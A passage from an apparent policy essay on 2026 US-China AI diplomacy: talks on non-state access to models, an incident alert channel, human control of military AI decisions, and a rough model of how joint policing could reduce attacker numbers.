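In May 2026, talks between the United States and China seemed to be mainly about keeping AI from small attackers. During President Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt the financial system, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Bessent also spoke of putting American practices and values into the rules and then rolling them out to the world, which might not appeal to China. On May 19, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Brookings' *How the US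 and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

By September the emphasis had moved to accidents. On September 20, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The talks left out chip export controls. Within a week, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to create the channel (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

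On November 10, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19, they still had to settle the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks. Trump told the same summit, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in ABP Live's *APEC Summit*.

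The most concrete result concerned the two countries' own armed forces. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. However, Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", so the agreement may not cover smaller strikes.

As of late November, neither government appears to have announced the protocol on non-state actors that Bessent promised in May. Two parts of the dialogue could still serve the same purpose. The two countries could use shared tests to identify models that are too dangerous to publish, and the incident channel to warn each other about a theft of weights or an attack by a criminal group. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

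### How much would be left for restricted AI to handle

Joint policing could make up for a large handicap if it greatly reduced the number of people able to attack. In the earlier example, 10,000 potential attackers created a 9.5% risk of catastrophe each year. If policing kept nine in ten of them from getting the means, the risk would fall to 1%. If restrictions on the defender then doubled each remaining person's chance of success, the risk would rise to 2%, still far below the 9.5% that an unrestricted defender would face without policing. This assumes that policing stops dangerous people as often as harmless ones, though the most skilled are probably the best at avoiding it.

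Such a large reduction in capable attackers is most plausible for biological weapons. Whichever AI attackers use, they still need samples, equipment and often made-to-order DNA, and states can control all of these. Resolution 1540 already requires many of these controls, and great powers would lose little by enforcing them properly. Restricted AI could then screen orders and watch for outbreaks with fewer capable attackers to defend against.

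Policing would help less against cyberattacks. An attacker needs little besides a computer and a model, and existing open-weight models would remain in circulation. Better security for weights could preserve the lead of several months that defenders usually have over open-weight models, and an agreement not to publish the most dangerous models could extend it. Defenders would still have to use that time to patch their systems. Policing would make almost no difference to influence campaigns, because models that write convincingly are already widely available.

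Joint policing would be harder against groups that a state protects. Every state would have promised not to support such groups, but the Soviet Union made a similar promise not to develop biological weapons and broke it. Cooperation can also end when governments need it most. Russia's help against the ransomware group REvil ended when Russia invaded Ukraine.

The other great power would remain as dangerous as before. It might even learn something useful, since a detailed account of how American companies guard their weights would help Chinese spies steal them, and vice versa. The two governments could avoid most of that risk by exchanging the names of suspected smugglers and warnings of thefts, but not the details of their own defenses.
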